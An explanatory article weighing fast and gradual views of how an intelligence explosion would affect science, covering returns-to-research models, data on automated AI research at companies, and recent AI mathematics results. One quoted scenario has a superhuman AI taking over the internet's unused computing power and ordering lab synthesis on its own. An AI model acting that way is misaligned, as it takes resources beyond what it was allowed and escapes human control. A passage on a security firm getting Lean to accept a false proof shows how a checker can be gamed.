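# Would an intelligence explosion solve science's open questions quickly, or would people and machines extend knowledge step by step?

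## The question and the two answers to it

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI, so that years of advances take months or less. People who expect one usually expect it to produce superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Forecasters who agree about how AI will progress disagree widely about what a superintelligence would do for the rest of science.

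On the fast view, most open scientific questions would become solvable within days to a few years, largely by reasoning. These would include what dark matter is, what causes ageing and how to cure a particular cancer. On the gradual view, AI would build on existing knowledge step by step, perhaps much faster than science advances today, but the pace would still depend on experiments and people.

Scientists choose a question, form a hypothesis, derive predictions from it, test them, revise the hypothesis and repeat. This cycle is called the research loop. A team that wants to cure pancreatic cancer might suspect that the tumour cells depend on a certain protein, predict that blocking the protein will kill them, try it on cells in a dish, find that half the cells survive, and start again with the survivors. Part of that work is thinking and part is waiting for cells to grow. Holders of the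 fast view believe that thinking has been the scarce part. Holders of the gradual view reply that once thinking is no longer scarce, waiting will take up nearly all the time.

### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought this was likely, and his paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

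Later definitions keep Good's chain of events and add that it would happen quickly. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion as a sequence in which human-level AI leads, "fairly rapidly", to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Good's reasoning shows that a machine could design a better machine, but not how much better it would be or how much work the design would take, so it does not establish that the process would be fast.

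Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is about that gap. In one scenario, an "intelligence fizzle", each gain takes exponentially more effort than the one before, so millions of minds as able as the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one. In another, the returns stay high and the machine's abilities grow far beyond ours. Yudkowsky also warns against confusing an intelligence explosion with a general economic speed-up. In an earlier model by the economist Robin Hanson, an economy of computer-emulated human brains doubles in size within months, although no mind in it is smarter than a person.

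Good went on to call the ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", which extends his argument from AI to the rest of science. The conclusion follows if inventing a medicine is entirely intellectual work. If it also requires testing the medicine on mice, a machine that surpasses every human intellect would still have to do those tests.

### The fast view in its early form

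The boldest early statements came from the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It used "singularity" to mean the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. In a self-description quoted in Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, the institute reasoned that because technology is a product of intelligence, smarter minds would create still smarter ones and the effect would snowball.

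*Why Work Toward the Singularity?* conceded some technical difficulties and added that humans "could probably solve those difficulties given hundreds of years to think about it". The LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper* page lists the essay among Yudkowsky's writings. The remark survives mainly because Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, quoted it to attack it in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium.

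If centuries of thought would be enough, the time needed depends on how fast a machine can think. *What is the Singularity?* (2010) argues that a millionfold speed-up over human thinking should be physically possible. Signals in the fastest human neurons travel at about 150 metres per second, two million times slower than light, and neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while chips at the time ran at about two billion cycles a second. At a millionfold speed-up, a subjective year passes in 31 seconds, and three hundred years of thinking would take a little over two and a half hours. In *What about the Singularity?*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers imagines a laboratory that finishes a human-level AI at noon on a Friday and leaves it running while the staff celebrate. After 72 hours at a million times human speed, the program has had the equivalent of more than 8,200 years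 to think unsupervised.

These figures describe what physics permits, not the measured speed of any AI system at scientific work. More recent writers assume far lower speeds. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, supposes in an essay discussed below that advanced AI will absorb information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 times human speed, a single AI would need three years to do the three centuries of thought. Millions of copies could share the work, but only where it can be divided.

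Kelly also quotes a scenario that shows what believers expected from all this thinking. In it, a smarter-than-human AI absorbs the internet's unused computing power within hours. In a few more hours it works out how artificial proteins fold. It then emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make custom short proteins, and two days later it receives molecules that assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced devices. Yudkowsky's example of a full explosion is a close variant in which the laboratories deliver in 72 hours.

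### Three claims that can fail separately

That story is persuasive partly because it treats three predictions as one. The first is that AI quickly makes itself much more intelligent. The second is that good theories then follow from data people have already collected. The third is that these theories yield recipes that work with little testing. A recipe here is a set of instructions complete enough that someone who follows them gets a working result without further research.

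The pancreatic tumour shows how each claim could be false on its own. If AI self-improvement stalls, there is no superintelligence to work on the tumour, and medicine has only the help of whatever AI exists at that point.

Suppose instead that self-improvement succeeds, and the resulting system reads everything published about the disease. It may find that four explanations fit the evidence equally well, because nobody has yet measured what would distinguish them. Amodei believes that particle physicists are in roughly this position now, with plenty of ingenious theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, counters that better reasoners need less evidence, and that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to find out. Those numbers are only illustrations. The dispute about inference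 is over how far intelligence can substitute for data, and the answer may differ between tumours and particles.

Finally, suppose the system also correctly identifies the protein the tumour depends on. A molecule that blocks the protein may still break down in the gut, damage the liver, or lose its effect after some months as resistant cells take over. All of that follows in principle from the laws of chemistry. But as Stephen Wolfram points out in *Can AI Solve Science?*, even when we know a system's rules, the only way to find out how it will behave may be to go through the steps. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty and Superintelligence* makes a similar point about medicine, arguing that there is no reason to presume a powerful AI would simply "know" the recipe for curing cancer, because intelligence consists largely of searching.

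Kelly's own objection is that experiments on living things take calendar time, however clever the experimenter. It applies to inference and recipes but hardly at all to self-improvement, so a person can firmly believe in an intelligence explosion and still expect medicine to advance gradually.

### What "solved" can mean

A good deal of the disagreement also comes from the word "solved". Someone who says that AI will solve pancreatic cancer might mean any of four things:

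1. A candidate explanation exists. Someone has proposed that the tumour depends on a certain protein, and the proposal fits the known facts.
2. Tests have confirmed the explanation. Blocking the protein stops the tumour in cells, in animals and in patients, and the rival explanations have failed.
3. A recipe exists. A competent laboratory can follow the instructions and make a drug that cures the disease at a stated dose.
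4. The technology is in use. Regulators have approved the drug, factories produce it, and patients receive it.

The fast view is most plausible for proposing explanations, which takes only thought and existing knowledge. A superintelligence might produce an excellent candidate explanation for a disease in an afternoon, and a newspaper might fairly report that it had worked out the cause, even though no patient's treatment had changed.

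The four do not always arrive in this order. People took aspirin for most of a century before pharmacologists explained how it relieves pain, so a recipe can come before a confirmed explanation. Not all four apply to every question, either. Astronomers who ask what dark matter consists of want a confirmed explanation, which need not lead to a product.

Public forecasts often mix these meanings. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as predicting "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony, and the discovery of all of physics". The first two would require technology to be in use across a planet or on another one. Discovering all of physics would require only confirmed theories, so a single date for all three would hardly make sense, even if each prediction came true.

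### Gradual need not mean slow

Gradual progress need not be disappointing, though some versions of the gradual view are modest. MIT FutureTech, which calls itself "cautiously ambivalent" about the size of AI companies' predictions, stresses that the use of AI models in science has grown near-exponentially for well over a decade, without any sudden break.

Other versions make much larger claims. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, the paper compresses the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. In this compressed timeline, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about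 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

The same paper forecasts uneven acceleration. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology would speed up most, because researchers in those fields can get far by reasoning or simulation. Drug development and high-energy physics would speed up less, because they depend on slow or expensive experiments. Even in the intelligence explosion the paper forecasts, experiments would still limit the pace of medicine. A cure for pancreatic cancer that would otherwise have been thirty years away might come in three or four years, after many experiments on mice and several rounds of trials in patients.

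Three or four years is also close to the longest time the fast view allows, so timing alone cannot distinguish the two positions. A better test is how the time was used. If the years went into growing tumours, running trials and correcting errors that nobody could have eliminated by reasoning alone, the gradual view was right about how discovery works, even if its more cautious supporters were badly wrong about the date.

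### Amodei's rejection of both extremes

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) argues for a position between two that he considers false. The first is that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days and solve every scientific and engineering problem almost at once. He answers that there are physical and practical limits on building hardware and conducting biological experiments, and that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". The second is that real-world data or social factors already limit progress so much that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He finds this equally implausible because he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very able people would make drastically faster progress, especially if they could direct real-world work as well as do analysis.

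In place of the two extremes, Amodei borrows a question from economics, asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and on what timescale. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does not help. Similarly, work on a cancer cure might run short of time for cells and animals to respond, clean data, or permission to test on people, and some of the biology may be too complex for anyone to predict. Amodei adds that limits may ease over time because intelligence can be used to remove them, for instance by inventing a laboratory method that replaces a long animal study. Even with these limits, he guesses that biology will make decades of progress in five to ten years.

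Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and he describes his predictions as guesses. A supporter of the fast view could object that his essay assumes too little about what AI will be able to do. Its "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A superintelligence would be well beyond that, and limits that stop a country of geniuses might not stop it. This objection works better for some limits than for others. Cells divide at the same rate however intelligent the researcher is. But the number of rounds of experiment the cure requires surely depends on who designs them, and nobody has measured how far that number would fall.

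## How automated AI research could multiply scientific labour

The fast view depends first on AI quickly making itself much more intelligent. For that to happen, AI systems have to take over the work of AI researchers, much of which is ordinary. A researcher thinks of a change to how the company trains its models, writes the code, tries the change on a small model, and includes it in the next large model if the results are good. An AI system that did all of this would be designing its own successor.

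### One trip round the loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop that needs no new chips. AI systems find a way to improve AI software (the data, algorithms, code and working methods that go into a model). The improvement may let the same chips run more copies of a model, by cutting the computation each copy needs, or produce a more capable model, by cutting the computation needed to train one to a given standard. Either way, a company gains more or better AI researchers, which should find the next improvement sooner.

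Engineers already use computers to design better computer chips, but Chan and colleagues think AI could take over far more of the work. Chip-design software speeds up part of an engineer's job, whereas AI might do nearly all of it, and then every improvement in AI would speed up nearly all of the research. They estimate that after full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce by 100 within months or years.

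Yudkowsky illustrates the loop with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. Each neutron gives rise to an average of k new ones, and the reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The level grew that slowly because k was above 1 only because of a few neutrons that are released late. With the same k but no late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each cycle takes as well as on how much it adds.

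Yudkowsky uses the nuclear pile to distinguish possible outcomes, without claiming that AI must behave like uranium. One outcome, which he calls "intelligence combustion", lies between the fizzle and the explosion. In this case k is only slightly above 1, AI gradually takes over intellectual work, and growth speeds up over a period in which people have some chance to react.

### Why AI research could speed up before other sciences

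An AI researcher can test a new training method by running a program and reading off a score, whereas a biologist testing whether a drug kills tumour cells has to grow the cells. Chan and colleagues expect companies to automate AI research before most other work, partly because its ideas can be tested on a computer, and partly because companies have a strong commercial motive and detailed records of how their own staff work. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) say in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that chip research is harder to automate, because chip specialists pass down much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, which leaves little for an AI to train on, and because they have to test their ideas on physical hardware.

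Even within AI research, some improvements take far longer than others. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the time needed for one cycle of improvement the generation time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) puts it at decades for inventing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, months for a better way of training a model from scratch, and seconds for redesigning the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions. But the scaffold accounts for only a small part of a model's performance, so he expects improvements to it to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

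### Returns to research effort

Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how fast good ideas run out. The usual measure is r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times a technology's performance doubles when the cumulative research on it doubles. If r is 2, doubling the cumulative research on a technology quadruples its performance.

Let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a company gets from a given amount of computation, and let S stand for all the research done so far. By the definition of r, A is proportional to S^r. If AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, the workforce is proportional to A, so S grows at a rate proportional to A. As a percentage of what is already there, S then grows in proportion to A/S. S itself is proportional to A^(1/r), and A's percentage growth is r times that of S, which gives

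growth rate of A ∝ A^(1 − 1/r)

When r is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and A grows at a constant rate. As A rises, growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

Suppose r is 1.5. Each doubling of A then takes about 1.59 times as much research as the one before, because ideas are getting harder to find. But the workforce has doubled in the meantime, so the next doubling takes 1.59 ÷ 2, or about 0.79 times as long. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research, which is more than a doubled workforce can make up for, and the next doubling takes about 1.19 times as long. This is how the first five doublings would go if the first took six months:

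| Months taken | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 7.1 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Third | 8.5 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Fourth | 10.1 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Fifth | 12.0 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Total for a 32-fold gain | 44 | 30 | 20 |

At r = 1.5, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 29 months. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes this would really happen. Something has to break the pattern before then, and the practical question is how many doublings come first.

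### How large r might be

Chan and colleagues rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and estimated central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Using the average, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. They assume the first would take 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. After about 17 months, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today.

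That result depends on r staying at these levels and on no other obstacle appearing, and r is very uncertain. For two of the three subfields, the 90% interval around the estimate includes values below 1, at which the loop would slow down. The data also come from years in which companies were buying chips very quickly. Some of the progress attributed to research may have come from the extra chips, in which case r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. The estimates could also be too low, because most of them leave out improvements made after the main training run and treat a more capable AI as a larger number of ordinary researchers, when one genius may be able to do what no number of mediocre researchers could.

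The simple formula above also assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues instead use a figure averaged from the same estimates, on which doubling the staff makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. In the economic models that Ord reviews, doubling the staff at most doubles the pace, because people working at the same time get in one another's way. With that upper limit and the same average r, the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months instead of 17. At r = 1.2 it takes about three years. These times are still very short, so if r is above 1 at all, a good deal depends on what else might slow progress.

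### What could hold the loop back

Computing power is one possible bottleneck, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues cite work by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu suggesting that software alone could not drive an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Tests on tiny models may be a poor guide to how huge ones behave, but researchers already extrapolate from small models to large ones, and an automated workforce might get better at it.

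Data might also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, models now learn a great deal from their own attempts, because a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. Much of AI research allows the same kind of checking. But Chan and colleagues expect progress in biology to depend more on feedback from the physical world, which is slower, noisier and more expensive.

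Some tasks may be impossible to automate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could turn an explosion into a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needs no computation, the other still needs as much as before, so overall efficiency can at most double. Progress at a partly automated laboratory might speed up sharply for a year and then return to its earlier pace.

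Finally, training a frontier model can take three months or more. In the example with r = 1.5, the fourth doubling takes three months and the tenth would take about three weeks. Later doublings would have to come several at a time from each training run, or from improving an existing model. Ord thinks generation time probably has a minimum. If so, growth could speed up for a while, settle at a fast but constant rate, and level off as the room for improvement runs out. This would still count as an intelligence explosion by the definition used here.

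### Software, chips and factories

If the fixed stock of chips limits the software loop, AI might improve the chips as well. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three types of intelligence explosion by how much of the work AI has to automate. In a software intelligence explosion, AI only has to improve software. In an AI-technology explosion, AI also does the research on better chips. In a full-stack explosion, AI and robots also build and run the chip factories, and mine and transport the raw materials.

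| Type | Slowest step in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training new models (months) | about 50% | about 10^12 times |
| AI-technology | Printing a new stock of chips (many months) | about 75% | about 10^18 times |
| Full-stack | Building new factories (years) | about 90% | about 10^23 times |

Davidson and colleagues stress that the numbers are very rough. The percentages assume that AI has already automated the relevant work, and they ignore regulation and conflict. The odds improve down the table because machines that can build more machines do not run short of inputs so easily. Doubling the number of robots doubles how many more they can build, at least until raw materials become scarce.

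The types of intelligence explosion that are more likely to accelerate are also slower to start. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, the software and chip-research loops fizzle out, and a full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024 and speeds up later. Significantly superhuman AI would then arrive only after a long industrial expansion. The order matters for the rest of science because a software explosion could produce superintelligence in a world whose laboratories had hardly changed, whereas by the end of a full-stack explosion robots would be able to build chip factories and presumably laboratories too.

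### How much AI research AI does now

All of these models describe what would happen after AI had automated the research. Companies have moved quickly in that direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's staff wrote their own code until 2023, pasted in short snippets from chatbots for the next two years, and then began using coding agents to write and edit whole files. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's own figures. AI's share of the code that the company approved rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI carried out by itself, with people supervising only in broad terms, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

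Spending has risen just as steeply at OpenAI. Willison (2026) describes a company chart showing that the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents rose from close to $0 in February to about $600 in late August. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures measures how much faster AI research is going. If writing code takes up half of a researcher's week, a machine that writes it instantly can at most double what the researcher gets done. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as AI produces it. The company compares this to Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science that the steps of a process that have not sped up limit how fast the whole can go. Current models'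 skills are also uneven. They generally beat human experts at optimisation problems even when the experts have 8 to 40 hours, as Cunningham and colleagues note, but they often fail at complicated debugging.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would speed up with no growth in chips or human staff. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of AI tests into one score, and estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They put r at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. At that value, the loop would sustain itself only if those 4.5 points doubled the productivity of AI research, a gain of about 15% per point. A rough estimate based on AI engineers' reports of their own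 productivity gives only 9% per point since coding agents arrived, so a doubling of efficiency now raises research productivity by about half.

On this evidence the threshold has not been reached, and Chan and colleagues agree. Using different indicators, Benjamin Todd similarly concludes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. The 9% figure is shaky, though, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. In a 2026 research note published by METR, which measures AI capabilities, Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

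Better data would help, but most of it belongs to the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds the existing evidence insufficient for forecasting automated AI research and warns that an extreme scenario may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of a research budget goes on machines, since test scores may not reflect what happens in real laboratories. The evidence also comes from a fairly small group of researchers. Whitfill is an author of both the estimates of r and the calibration that puts the threshold at 15%, and Tom Davidson is an author of both Chan and colleagues' paper and the study of the three explosions.

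### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that believers in an intelligence explosion have not come close to justifying the growth they expect. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI might approach human intelligence, but objects to the idea that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. In one model he criticises, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

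Thorstad argues that a claim like this needs extraordinary evidence, and that past growth is a poor guide. For example, world population grew so fast in the twentieth century that a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. He finds the philosopher David Chalmers's defence of an explosion especially thin. Chalmers holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supports this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad points out that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available.

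He also compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first, and using AI as the researcher would not restock the pond. The productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. But r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, and for chips it was still high. Over those 43 years, chip capacity doubled about twenty times while research effort doubled only about four times. Davidson and colleagues find about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of research. Their figure covers equipment as well as thinking, so r for thinking alone would be lower. Growth can still accelerate as ideas get harder to find, if each improvement adds enough to the workforce.

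Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI can speed up only nine-tenths of a process, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Davidson and others later found, in theoretical work, that sufficiently fast automation could in principle overcome such bottlenecks, but Chan and colleagues admit that nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks matter. Still, a tenfold speed-up would fit a year's progress into about five weeks.

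The same difference of scale weakens his argument from physical limits. He observes that energy and the size of atoms are already slowing the improvement of chips. But Chan and colleagues' tenfold pace requires only about eight and a half doublings of software efficiency, roughly a 360-fold gain, and Davidson and colleagues guess that software has room to improve a trillionfold. That guess could be several orders of magnitude too high without ruling out the tenfold pace.

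Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computation have brought only linear gains. Ord replies that, at least for games, this depends on the scale used to measure performance. The Elo ratings used in chess are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning, and chess programs have improved exponentially on that measure. His reply also raises a problem for people who expect an intelligence explosion, because if the choice of scale is arbitrary, it is unclear what it would mean for intelligence to double.

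Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that AI's intelligence will quickly increase by many orders of magnitude. His arguments are much weaker against a smaller explosion in which efficiency rises a few hundredfold, and that might be enough to change science a great deal.

### What science would receive

Most of the models count labour to avoid the problem of measuring intelligence. Ord says such a model describes a labour explosion, in which there are ever more researchers but not necessarily better ones. He regards it as a lower limit, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

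Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models generated about half a million tokens in the equivalent of a researcher's working day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error. This assumes that an AI as good as a top human expert would need no more computing power than today's models.

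Automated researchers might not be equally good at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop in which AI improves AI needs only the narrow abilities, so it could produce systems that are superb at designing training methods but mediocre at biology, particularly if biology lacked the data or quick feedback needed to train them.

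If the abilities did carry over, the new researchers would start from the measurements people had already made. The loop described here runs on computation and produces better software, but it doesn't observe cells, stars or new materials. Ord notes that even an optimal reasoner would need to perform experiments to gain knowledge. Twenty million researchers assigned to the pancreatic tumour could together read everything published about it in a morning, but someone would still have to make any missing measurements.

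## Mathematics, where reasoning alone can settle a question

Mathematicians don't have to wait for measurements. Whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, for example, depends only on logic. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, points out that in pure mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science, the problem, the proposed answers and the decisive check all fit inside a computer. An AI system can therefore do the whole cycle of research in these fields without a laboratory or a telescope. If an intelligence explosion would solve open questions quickly in any field, it should do so in mathematics, and since May 2026 there has been plenty of evidence by which to judge that view.

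### Searching with an automatic score

The simplest way to use this advantage is to let a language model guess and have an ordinary program mark the guesses. Google DeepMind's FunSearch did this in 2023 with the cap set problem, which players of the card game Set know in miniature. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features, and each feature comes in three versions. Three cards form a set if, on every feature, they are all alike or all different. The largest collection that contains no set has 20 cards. Mathematicians want to know how large such collections can get as the number of features grows. FunSearch worked like this:

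1. People wrote a scoring program. It ran a candidate program, checked that the collection it built contained no set, and counted the cards.
2. A language model received some of the best candidate programs so far and wrote a new one.
3. The scoring program ran the new candidate and discarded it if it crashed or broke the rules.
4. Successful candidates joined a pool, which supplied the examples for the next round.

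Most of the guesses could be useless without doing harm, because checking them took little computation and a wrong one could not pass. DeBardeleben reports that FunSearch produced the largest improvement in 20 years to the lower bound on how fast these collections grow.

AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, runs a similar loop on a wider range of problems, using language models to edit existing code. One of its targets was matrix multiplication, an operation that computers perform constantly in graphics and AI. The textbook method for multiplying two 4×4 grids of numbers uses 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 uses 49. AlphaEvolve found one that uses 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. A large matrix can be split into a 4×4 grid of blocks, and each block split again, so the saving of one multiplication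 in 49 compounds. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, it comes to about 12% of the multiplications.

Another example is the degree-diameter problem in network design, which is to find the largest network in which no point has more than a given number of links and every point can reach every other within a given number of steps. With at most three links and two steps, the answer is ten points. For most larger values nobody knows the answer, and a public table lists the best network found so far for 126 combinations of the two limits. DeBardeleben counts 192 records replaced in 2026 up to 7 October, across 80 of those combinations. He cautions that the table's history is incomplete and that the timing does not prove AI caused the burst of new records.

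These searches can show that a network of a certain size exists, but they usually can't rule out a larger one because there are far too many possibilities to try. Ruling it out takes a proof, which is harder to check than an example.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs for a computer to check. A small part of its code, the kernel, starts from basic axioms and rejects any step that does not follow. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Lean gives an AI system searching for a proof the same sort of automatic marking that FunSearch had for cap sets.

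If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the statement in the code follows from the axioms, but that statement may not be the one the mathematician meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's two-line Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because the kernel would accept a proof of the easier statement.

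A proof may also depend on a hidden assumption. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security firm got Lean to display a very short proof as correct. Two parts of Lean gave different results for cutting a piece out of a text at an impossibly distant position. One returned nothing and the other returned the whole text, so the firm could derive a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Lean's kernel was sound, but the proof used an extra axiom that amounts to trusting Lean's compiler. A standard command that lists a proof's axioms exposed it.

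Writing a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, used to be so slow that few people bothered. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard holds a five-year grant to do it for Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's model Claude did it in 11 days, in 13 million lines of code, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Buzzard compiled the code and said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s. The achievement matters here because AI can now produce the machine-checkable version of a proof as well as the idea, which removes a delay.

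### From unit distances to Navier–Stokes

The recent run of results began in May 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a plane. He conjectured that for large n the number grows only barely faster than n, and more slowly than n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. The model found arrangements in which the number grows at least as fast as n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ above zero. The news site TensorFeed reports that the mathematicians Tim Gowers and Will Sawin verified the disproof, and that Sawin showed δ could be 0.014.

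In September OpenAI announced a much bigger result, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite within a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's proof constructs a flow that breaks down. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?*, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches along its axis and speeds up as its centre shrinks.

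Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account. On 1 September the company heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and it set its internal model to work on all the open ones. Up to 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes. They had a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean.

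Eighty-eight hours fits the fast view well, but it may not show what the AI could do without a head start. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems with a lot of help from AI, and had made a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster says OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt after information about their work reached the company. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the drafts he and Alpöge had put into its coding tool, and says the company did not answer that question. Knowing that a problem has just been solved, and roughly how, can save a great deal of searching.

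The proof was also harder to check than one might expect from a Lean certificate. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen nevertheless thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

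### The 722 manuscripts and the problems left over

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid service. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists among the claimed results a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

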